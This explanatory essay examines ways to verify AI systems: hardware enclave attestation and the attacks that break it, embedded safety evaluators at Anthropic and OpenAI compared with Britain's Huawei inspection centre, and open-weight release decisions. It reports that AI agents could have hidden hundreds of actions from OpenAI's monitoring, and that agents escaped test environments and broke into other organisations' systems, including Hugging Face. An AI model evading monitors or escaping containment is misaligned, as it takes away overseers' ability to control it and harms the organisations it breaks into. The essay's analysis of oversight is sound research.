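In 2025, two research teams disclosed attacks called TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which extract secrets from enclaves by tampering with a server's memory hardware. Together, the attacks affected Intel and AMD enclaves. Both need physical access to the server, and *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. On Intel's SGX and TDX, an attacker can extract the key that signs attestations and use it to produce a valid report for software that is not running in an enclave.

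Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to resist such attacks. AMD's firmware checks the memory at start-up to defend against an earlier attack called BadRAM, but Battering RAM evades this kind of check. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces both 2025 attacks to the way current chips encrypt memory, which manufacturers can change only in new hardware. The vendors' position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but it does not help a developer who ships an encrypted model to a customer it does not trust.

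In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone, with no physical access, to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. The attack requires full control of the server's ordinary software and the ability to replace its firmware. A dishonest cloud company has that much control, and an intruder might too. Enclaves are supposed to withstand both.

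AMD derives the signing key for each firmware version from the root secret, so anyone who has the secret can forge a report showing the newest, fully repaired version. AMD published a security notice about the first stage of the attack, which gives the attacker control of the security processor. But it told Shen and Qin that the extraction of the secret needed no action, because it depends on a flaw AMD had already disclosed. That reply does not help users, who cannot tell a forged report from a real one. The safest course is probably to refuse reports from Milan processors.

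Attackers can also exploit the connection to an enclave without breaking the enclave. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A user's device can check a genuine enclave and then send its encrypted data to a different machine without detecting the switch. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp. A diverted connection is most dangerous when the attacker also has physical access to the machine receiving the data.

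### Proving where a machine is

An attestation identifies the software and the chip but not the chip's location, so one from an attacker's home looks as valid as one from a guarded data centre. Several proposed fixes try to add the location.

Rezabek and colleagues want the cloud company to confirm that the server is in its data centre. Many servers have a second security component, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records the software loaded at start-up. The cloud company certifies the TPM's key, and users then check that the enclave's report and the TPM's record describe the same start-up on the same machine. If an attacker combines a report from a machine at home with a TPM record from a real data centre, the two do not match. The team built a working version on Google's servers with Intel TDX.

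Users of this scheme have to trust the cloud company as well as the chip maker. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future business by attacking its own servers than it could gain. This argument is plausible when a large cloud company hosts someone else's program, but less convincing when the company is checking its own AI service or when a government can order it to cooperate.

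TEE Anchor needs no TPM. Every processor that supports enclaves has a unique ID number, which appears in its attestation or in the manufacturer's certificates. An organisation records the numbers of the machines it guards and signs a certificate for each one. Users run the usual attestation, then check that the chip's number matches one of the organisation's certificates. Someone who has extracted the signing key from their own chip still cannot pass that chip off as one of the organisation's, because the manufacturer ties each key to one chip. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests, compared with the 300 to 550 milliseconds that Rezabek and colleagues reported for a TPM.

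Any organisation can issue these certificates, and can withdraw one without waiting for the chip maker. Users have to trust the organisation to buy genuine hardware and guard its machines. Sakurai does not consider attackers who can access those machines, so a certificate from a careless or dishonest organisation gives little assurance.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance spreads this trust across its members, who keep a shared public register of chips and their locations. Adding a machine requires demanding checks, such as members witnessing it in person, and a majority vote. Users therefore rely on most members being honest rather than on any single organisation.

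All these repairs work by showing that somebody trustworthy has the machine, so they help users of hosted systems. They cannot protect an enclave from a customer who has the machine and wants to break it. A developer could require proof that the machine is in a guarded data centre before releasing the weights, but then the customer is renting a machine again and the model is no longer on their premises.

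### Guarding a machine against its owner

Attestation was controversial long before anyone used it for AI. About two decades ago, an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group promoted chips with a built-in key that the computer's owner cannot read. Supporters expected the chips to make computers safer and more resistant to viruses. Richard Stallman, who founded the GNU Project, called this "treacherous computing" because the hardware could enforce other people's rules against the owner. For example, a record company could send a song only to machines that attested to running an approved player, and that player could block copying.

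Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, warned that whoever controlled such a system would have enormous power. A court could compel an author to censor a document, and if the author refused, the company that made the word processor could delete the document remotely. Companies could also make it hard for customers to switch to a rival's software. A law firm with protected documents from a thousand clients would need each client's permission to read those documents in the new software.

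Some critics proposed a compromise called owner override, which would let an owner who was physically present make the computer attest to whatever they chose, for example that it was running one browser when it was running another. Members of the Trusted Computing Group refused, and supporters of attestation argued that the override would make it worthless to everyone else. This argument is correct but incomplete. Owner override would let every owner forge reports, much as the Milan attack does, so users could no longer rely on a report from a cloud company's server.

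Whether the objection applies therefore depends on who owns the machine. In Apple's system, the enclave protects people who send requests from the companies that run the servers. The messaging service Signal also uses enclaves. Few free-software supporters would want a cloud company to be able to deceive its users. When a developer ships an encrypted model to a customer, the hardware restrains the customer who owns it, as Stallman feared. People may accept this for a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons, but the same hardware would also enforce a filter that blocked criticism of a government.

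A public log would at least let owners see which rules a model enforces, even if they could not change them, but it would not let them inspect the chip. Shen and Qin found no public documentation of how AMD protects its root secret, and had to reverse-engineer the firmware to work out the design. Although AMD has published some of its firmware since 2023, buyers still cannot readily check that a finished chip matches its design.

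## Can trusted inspectors stand in for public transparency?

A proof or a chip can identify the filter that a provider ran, but someone still has to judge whether the filter works. A developer that wants to keep its code or weights secret can show them to a few outsiders, who report to everyone else. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company works with evaluators because some information about its safety work could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic shows evaluators this information in private and has them publish their evidence and conclusions.

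The public then relies on the inspectors' word instead of the developer's. Four tests help to show whether that is an improvement:

1. Depth of access: can the inspectors see enough to find problems that the developer has missed or hidden?
2. Independence: can the developer influence the findings by choosing, paying or dismissing the inspectors?
3. Freedom to publish: can the inspectors report unwelcome findings, and say so when the developer makes them leave something out?
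4. Match with the version in use: did the inspectors examine the same system that people actually use?

### Britain's inspection of Huawei

British telephone networks use a lot of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. To manage the risk, the government and Huawei agreed to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury in November 2010. Its staff search Huawei's products and source code for vulnerabilities and report what they find to the phone companies, Huawei and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. If a flaw is serious enough to matter nationally, they can delay giving Huawei the details, as they did in 2019.

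Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and paid for it. ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BT's Chinese Kit* (2013) reports that Parliament's intelligence committee saw a risk of Huawei "effectively policing themselves" and wanted GCHQ to take over. The National Security Adviser decided against this in a review published as the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Huawei had signed confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have made it harder to show the code to anyone who was not an employee. The government therefore accepted less independent inspection in return for deeper access to the code.

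To compensate, the review put GCHQ in charge of senior appointments and created an oversight board with a GCHQ chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. All permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The government also paid Ernst & Young to check every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

These audits found no major problems, but they did not cover the quality of the technical work or whether the whole arrangement made sense. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) shows that the centre still depended on Huawei. The centre's director managed money and hiring under a letter of authority from the company, and Huawei was late in renewing it at the end of 2020. In the same year, a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

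### What the inspectors found

The centre's findings were still harsh. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre's 38 staff reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies in 2018. In the software for a 4G base station, they found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. A later release had only six copies, but it still contained code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

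Another discovery shows why inspectors need the source code and not just a company's description of its methods. If a program copies data from one part of memory to another without checking that it will fit, an attacker can sometimes use the overflow to take control of the machine. Huawei's own rules required safe copying functions, which make this check. The inspectors found code that redefined a safe function as an unsafe one, so programmers could appear to follow the rule while breaking it. The board concluded that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice".

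The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. Inspection provides only limited evidence of whether a flaw is deliberate, because a programmer could disguise a planted vulnerability as an ordinary mistake. The distinction matters less to a phone company, since an attacker can exploit the flaw either way.

The board published these findings even though a Huawei executive was its deputy chair and its members approved each report unanimously. Its rules required members to keep Huawei's information confidential but gave GCHQ the final decision if members disagreed.

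### Eight years to match source and program

The centre had much more trouble showing that the code it inspected was the code running in British networks. Its staff needed a slightly looser version of a reproducible build, in which the program they compiled could differ from Huawei's as long as the differences were easy to explain.

The inspectors first tried to rebuild the program in 2011 and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that the delivery team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British companies had bought. The centre appears not to have received the full code until 2017, yet the 2013 review had described the centre's access to Huawei's products and code as complete. Inspectors can evidently be wrong about how much a company is showing them, and trying to rebuild the program is a good way to find out.

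Having the full code did not solve the problem. Huawei compiled its products on machines that still held leftovers from earlier builds, and it used outdated tools, some of which could produce different results from the same source. By early 2019 the centre had a repeatable build of one product, but no British phone company could install that version. By the end of the year it had verified eight builds, each through a special project rather than Huawei's routine process. It also had to examine five versions of the same 5G base station, because Britain's four operators were not all running the same software.

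The board pointed out that even a successful match would not show that the code was well written or secure. Year after year, it offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

AI companies have begun to let inspectors in. Earlier reviews depended on what a company chose to supply. For example, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

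In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Unlike an outside reviewer, an embedded team can follow up on something it comes across without first having to know which document to request.

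Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing what they cover. But evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. One of them is the nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

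Independence is harder to establish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Such ties would probably require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

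The Huawei centre's inspectors were on Huawei's payroll and still made harsh findings, which suggests that inspectors can be close to a company and still criticize it. But a government agency supervised them, and that agency could advise phone companies to stop buying from Huawei. METR has no comparable backing. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could do little more than say so in public.

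### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds details about its own part:

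| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two assessments, with a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
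| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests reveal deception, manipulation and gaming of the grading | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms on which Apollo can publish its findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists the permitted grounds as technical infeasibility, security risks and intellectual property. These are broad enough to cover much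 of what matters about an unreleased model, so how much Apollo sees depends on how OpenAI uses them.

OpenAI can also request delays. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding they cannot use, such as evidence that training has rewarded a model for deception.

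Critics think the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx adds that none of the assessors can read employees' internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

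### What an early pilot found

Neither Apollo's four months nor Transluce's six weeks had ended by early December, so the most concrete findings come from an earlier pilot. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

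They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, and that the findings helped it strengthen those safeguards. METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

The pilot gave evaluators deep access but little freedom to publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers of the summary therefore cannot tell whether anything important is missing. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions is a clear improvement.

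The pilot also shows how quickly an inspection can go out of date. The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. Huawei's inspectors had to match a program to equipment that phone companies might keep for years, whereas a provider can change a hosted model or its filters within hours.

OpenAI's November assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they leave open whether customers later receive the same models with the same safeguards. Ansari's list of threats that regulators should plan for includes a company lying about which model it has deployed. If an inspector recorded the hashes of the weights and filters, remote attestation could link the inspector's report to the version that customers use.

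Inspectors can also lack the time and staff to read all the records they are given. After OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site investigating. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes them acknowledging that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

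### Can employees speak to the inspectors?

Employees often know where the problems are, so inspectors need to talk to them without putting their jobs at risk. A dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about whether this is possible. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company announced the dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 9 October. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

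The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about how employees share secrets with an evaluator, and enforcing it can still frighten other employees into silence. The public accounts do not establish whether the penalty fitted the breach, but they show that these employees had no clear protection when they dealt with an outside evaluator, even at a company that had just promised evaluators deep access.

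The November terms set out a formal process for such contact, but OpenAI controls most of it. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A tip can therefore still lead to a published finding if Apollo can find the evidence elsewhere, which is harder without Slack. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

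### Judging a safeguard and keeping it running

Inspectors can check things that a technical proof does not cover. In the pilot at OpenAI, a cryptographic proof that the monitoring software had run would have been valid even while an agent hid its actions from that software. People who could read the code and try to defeat the monitoring found the weakness. Inspectors can also learn whether staff follow their own rules, whether anyone acts on an alarm, and whether a company knew about a problem before it released a model. Some of this is impossible to discover by querying a hosted system.

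However, inspectors see a system only at certain times, and they usually cannot make the company act. The NCSC required Huawei to patch a set of serious flaws in broadband equipment and rewrite the code behind them. Huawei delivered the patch on time but did not finish the rewrite by the end of the year, and its repair added a command that switched off other protections. The centre discovered this because it checked again, which an assessor who leaves after six weeks cannot do.

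A filter inside a secure enclave checks every request, which inspectors cannot do even if they stay at the company. Inspectors also cannot control copies of a model outside the company.

### Inspectors with legal powers

Anthropic and OpenAI had both pledged to work with independent evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but each still chose which inspectors to invite and negotiated the terms. A regulator can inspect without being invited. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

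These powers address the weakness that Gyges sees in METR's position, because a company cannot dismiss the Commission. They also allow some enforcement, since a provider that ignores a finding could lose its European customers. They don't guarantee that the Commission has enough skilled people to find problems. Even for telephone equipment, Britain's 2013 review noted an apparent shortage of people with the skills to fill all the posts at the Huawei centre and in government.

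The Commission may soon use its powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

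Some lawyers argue that the law does not cover such tests. The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. On this view, the Commission can examine a model once it is on the EU market, but not experiments done on it before then.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant its test to stay inside a closed environment, but the model reached Hugging Face's real systems, and the Act does not make clear which of these facts should count. Ansari also cites legal research finding that the Act covers AI systems a company uses internally, with only narrow exceptions, although regulators have yet to work out what this requires in practice. If the lawyers who favour a broad exemption are right, the Commission's inspectors would have no authority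 over the tests in which the break-ins happened, and outsiders would again depend on evaluators the companies invite.

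## When is it better to release openly, and when to keep a system closed?

Publishing a program's source code helps both the people who want to repair it and the people who want to attack it. The security researcher Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under standard assumptions, it helps both equally. His later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, explains the reasoning and lists ways the real world departs from those assumptions.

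### Why the two effects can cancel

Anderson starts from a model of how testing makes software more reliable. If a bug causes *ε* failures per hour of testing on average, the chance that nobody has found it after *t* hours is e^(−*εt*). Testers soon find the bugs that cause frequent failures, so most of those that remain are rare ones. In a large program, the initial number of bugs with a rate close to *ε* is roughly proportional to *K*/*ε*, where *K* is higher for worse code. Adding up the failures from all the bugs that remain gives the program's failure rate:

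∫ *ε* · (*K*/*ε*) · e^(−*εt*) d*ε* = *K*/*t*

Ten times as much testing therefore cuts the failure rate to a tenth. The same applies to security flaws if "failure" means that someone finds a way in.

Now suppose hiding the source code makes every bug *λ* times harder to find. After *t* hours, testers have done the equivalent of only *t*/*λ* hours of open testing, so more bugs remain. An attacker with the code would find them at a rate of *λK*/*t*. But the attacker doesn't have the code either, so they work *λ* times more slowly, which brings the rate back to *K*/*t*.

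For example, take *K* = 1, *λ* = 5 and 10,000 hours of testing. An attacker needs 10,000 hours on average to find a flaw in the open program. The closed program has had the equivalent of 2,000 hours of testing, so an attacker with the code would need 2,000 hours. Without the code, the attacker needs five times as long, so the average is again 10,000 hours.

Secrecy does help if the developer's staff test with the code and attackers work without it. Anderson expected this advantage to fade quickly in a large commercial product, because tens of thousands of outside trial users soon do far more testing than the staff. The result also assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that they are independent, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately.

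### What breaks the tie

Fixes are rarely immediate. Anderson cites research showing that IBM typically fixed a mainframe bug the eighth time customers reported it. Customers also put off installing patches in case they break something else. An open project that publishes a fix before shipping it shows attackers where to look for the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

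Attackers also need only one flaw. Suppose a program has a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of having already found that bug.

Other asymmetries favour openness. Programmers may take more care over code that strangers will read, and users of open software may be better at reporting problems. Companies with secret products sometimes leave a known flaw unfixed until publicity forces them to act. Anderson's team once gave a company time to fix a flaw before publishing an attack, but the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. Secrecy can also hide weaknesses until many are discovered at once. For about 20 years, few outsiders studied the processors that protect cash machine PINs. After researchers published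 the first attacks in 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology lost most of its value.

For ordinary software, the balance varies from case to case. For a restrictive safeguard in an AI model, it favors keeping the system closed much more strongly, because people who want to remove the safeguard from a published model will not install repairs. In Anderson's formula, *t* stops growing for their copy. If the developer tested the safeguard for 1,000 hours before release, its failure rate stays at *K*/1,000 however many flaws researchers find later. For a hosted model, *t* keeps growing because every repair reaches every user.

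### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distilling American models.

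Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, and PPC Land put the number at 77 three days later. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put it at 235 by 2 August.

The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It still opposes a ban, arguing that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability. It adds that closed models can also suffer break-ins or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. In July, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse a break-in, which supports the point about defenders. The letter's comparison with open-source software is less convincing, given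 the problem of patching restrictive safeguards. Many signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them.

Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells closed models, replied in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights. He described models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and acknowledged that it would have to be global to work. Such a rule would still be harder for open models to meet, because testers would have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards.

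Amodei disagrees with the letter mainly over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. This is an extreme form of Anderson's patch delay. A software company, by contrast, can ship a repair within days, so giving both sides a better bug-finder may help them about equally.

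In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer of open-weight models, argues for releasing models in stages. It says a safe release depends on both the model and the world's readiness for it. A developer might begin with monitored access over the internet, hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders, and widen access when the evidence supports it. Defenders need capable models to prepare, but each expansion also lets in more people who might misuse them. The stages must also follow one another quickly enough that what defenders learn is still useful.

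Others would rely more on society's other defences. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) points to banks that block suspicious payments, security companies that fix vulnerabilities, and suppliers that control fertiliser and synthetic DNA. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. Otherwise, it argues, everyone would depend on a few companies for an essential technology. The article accepts that governments could require outside testing before release.

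Part of its case was that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim was easier to defend in August 2025 than after GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. The need for other defences has grown since then. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models have made it pointless to debate whether to keep hacking abilities from the public, and that organisations therefore have to prepare for attackers who have them.

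### Marginal risk and irreversibility

Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost none, because books and videos already explain it. The size of the marginal risk depends on which existing tools the release is compared with. Thinking Machines Lab compared its Inkling models with other open-weight models and concluded that they were unlikely to add material risk. It had run its own tests, given four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous it could become. Closed models are a less suitable baseline because their filters and account bans stop some people from getting help that an open model of the same ability would give them.

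Comparing each release only with the last one can also hide a rise in total risk. If ten releases in a row each raise the total by 5%, every developer can call its own contribution small, but the total rises by 63%.

Waiting is more valuable when a release cannot be undone. A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall weights that are already public. If a developer waits three months and finds nothing wrong, users have lost three months of benefits. If it publishes immediately and someone then discovers a serious danger, the model remains available indefinitely, and people may find more harmful uses for it as other tools improve.

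The benefit of withholding a model depends on what other developers do. If another developer is about to publish an equally capable model, withholding this one only delays the danger. The delay is still worthwhile if defenders can use it to repair their systems.

### How far behind are open models?

An open model's lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag on 3 December using an index of general ability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

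The research group Epoch AI found that open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported in October that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The two estimates measure different skills, and open models seem to be further behind in hacking than they are overall. Epoch AI's own figures also suggest this, with an average general lag of four months since January 2026. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a similar range for hacking of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

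Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the cybersecurity estimate to 16 October, before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The new model may have narrowed the hacking gap, though probably by less than its general score suggests, because Moonshot had deliberately limited its hacking ability. Raschka's figure also depends on the date, since it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. It was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

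Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones can differ by months depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. By Raschka's method, the earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed six months, reasoning that the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practice. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, so open models are probably further behind companies' best unreleased models.

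How the lag affects marginal risk depends on whether the released model leads the open field. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, anyone could already download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a higher general score. Ergo could still add risk in an area where it is stronger, such as one that Moonshot had filtered. A model that leads the open field, by contrast, gives people abilities they could previously get only through a monitored service.

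Many people also cannot run the leading open models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla lists a setup with at least 64 AI chips for serving it. Someone with a single chip has to use a smaller model, so the lag is longer for them.

The lag also gives the developer of an open model time to learn before a release it cannot reverse. If closed models have had the same abilities for three months, their providers will have seen some of the ways people try to misuse them. Defenders can also use the closed models during those months to find and repair software flaws. Three months may be enough to patch a browser, but it is far too short to prepare for a new biological virus.

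### Two ways to decide

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes several levels of access in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), with each model's level depending on its demonstrated safety. Under this approach, a developer should publish the weights only when it has credible evidence that the risks can be effectively reduced. AI Frontiers puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a model, so the two would often disagree when the evidence is thin. Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

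Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, give a more detailed procedure. They wrote it for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. It has four considerations: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do once someone has altered it, and how well society can withstand the harm. The risk is too high when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The result is one of three zones:

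| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even for versions without safeguards | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protections | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a line set in advance for a particular danger | Suspend release |

Tse and colleagues recommend lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. They cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai widened access over the internet and later published the weights. The staging gave defenders some time, but the yellow zone's protections end when the weights are published, so a delay reduces risk only if something improves in the meantime. Their framework also leaves the final decision to an overall judgement, which lets a developer that wants to publish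 interpret the evidence generously.

### One model, step by step

Suppose a developer has trained a large model that programs well and is about three months behind the best closed models. The developer has filtered hazardous virology out of the training data. It tests the model on 100 hacking tasks and 100 tasks in hazardous biology, with these invented results:

| Tasks solved | With refusals | After fine-tuning removes them | Best existing open model, refusals removed |
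|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 12 | 62 | 50 |
| Hazardous biology | 3 | 21 | 20 |

The framework has six stages:

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer lists attacks on software and help with biological weapons as possible misuse. It also lists an accident: a business might weaken the refusals without noticing while fine-tuning the model on its own data.
2. **Set the thresholds.** The framework gives no test scores, so suppose the developer puts the start of the yellow zone at 40 tasks for hacking and 30 for biology, and the start of the red zone at 80 and 50. It would set higher limits for a hosted model.
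3. **Analyse the risk.** The developer uses the scores after fine-tuning, because a skilled team could remove the refusals and share the result with everyone else. Compared with the best existing open model, the new one solves 12 more hacking tasks and one more biology task.
4. **Evaluate it.** The model is in the yellow zone for hacking and the green zone for biology. The developer cannot publish only the harmless half of the weights, so the hacking result decides.
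5. **Reduce the risk.** Vetted defenders use the model to search common software for flaws, and the software's makers ship repairs. The developer then offers the model as a hosted service with filters. It publishes the weights only if users have installed enough of the repairs to make the remaining risk acceptable, and tests the model again if it has changed the training in the meantime.
6. **Govern the release.** The developer publishes its test results with the weights and arranges for hosting websites to pass on reports of misuse. If the model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can warn defenders and ask websites to remove copies, but it cannot recall the ones people have downloaded.

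Changing a few numbers would change the decision. If another developer had already published a model that solved 65 hacking tasks, holding this one back would prevent little additional harm, so publishing it immediately would be easier to justify. If the fine-tuned model had solved 55 biology tasks, the developer would have to suspend the release, even if vetted defenders could have a few months of access, because defences against a new virus take years to build.
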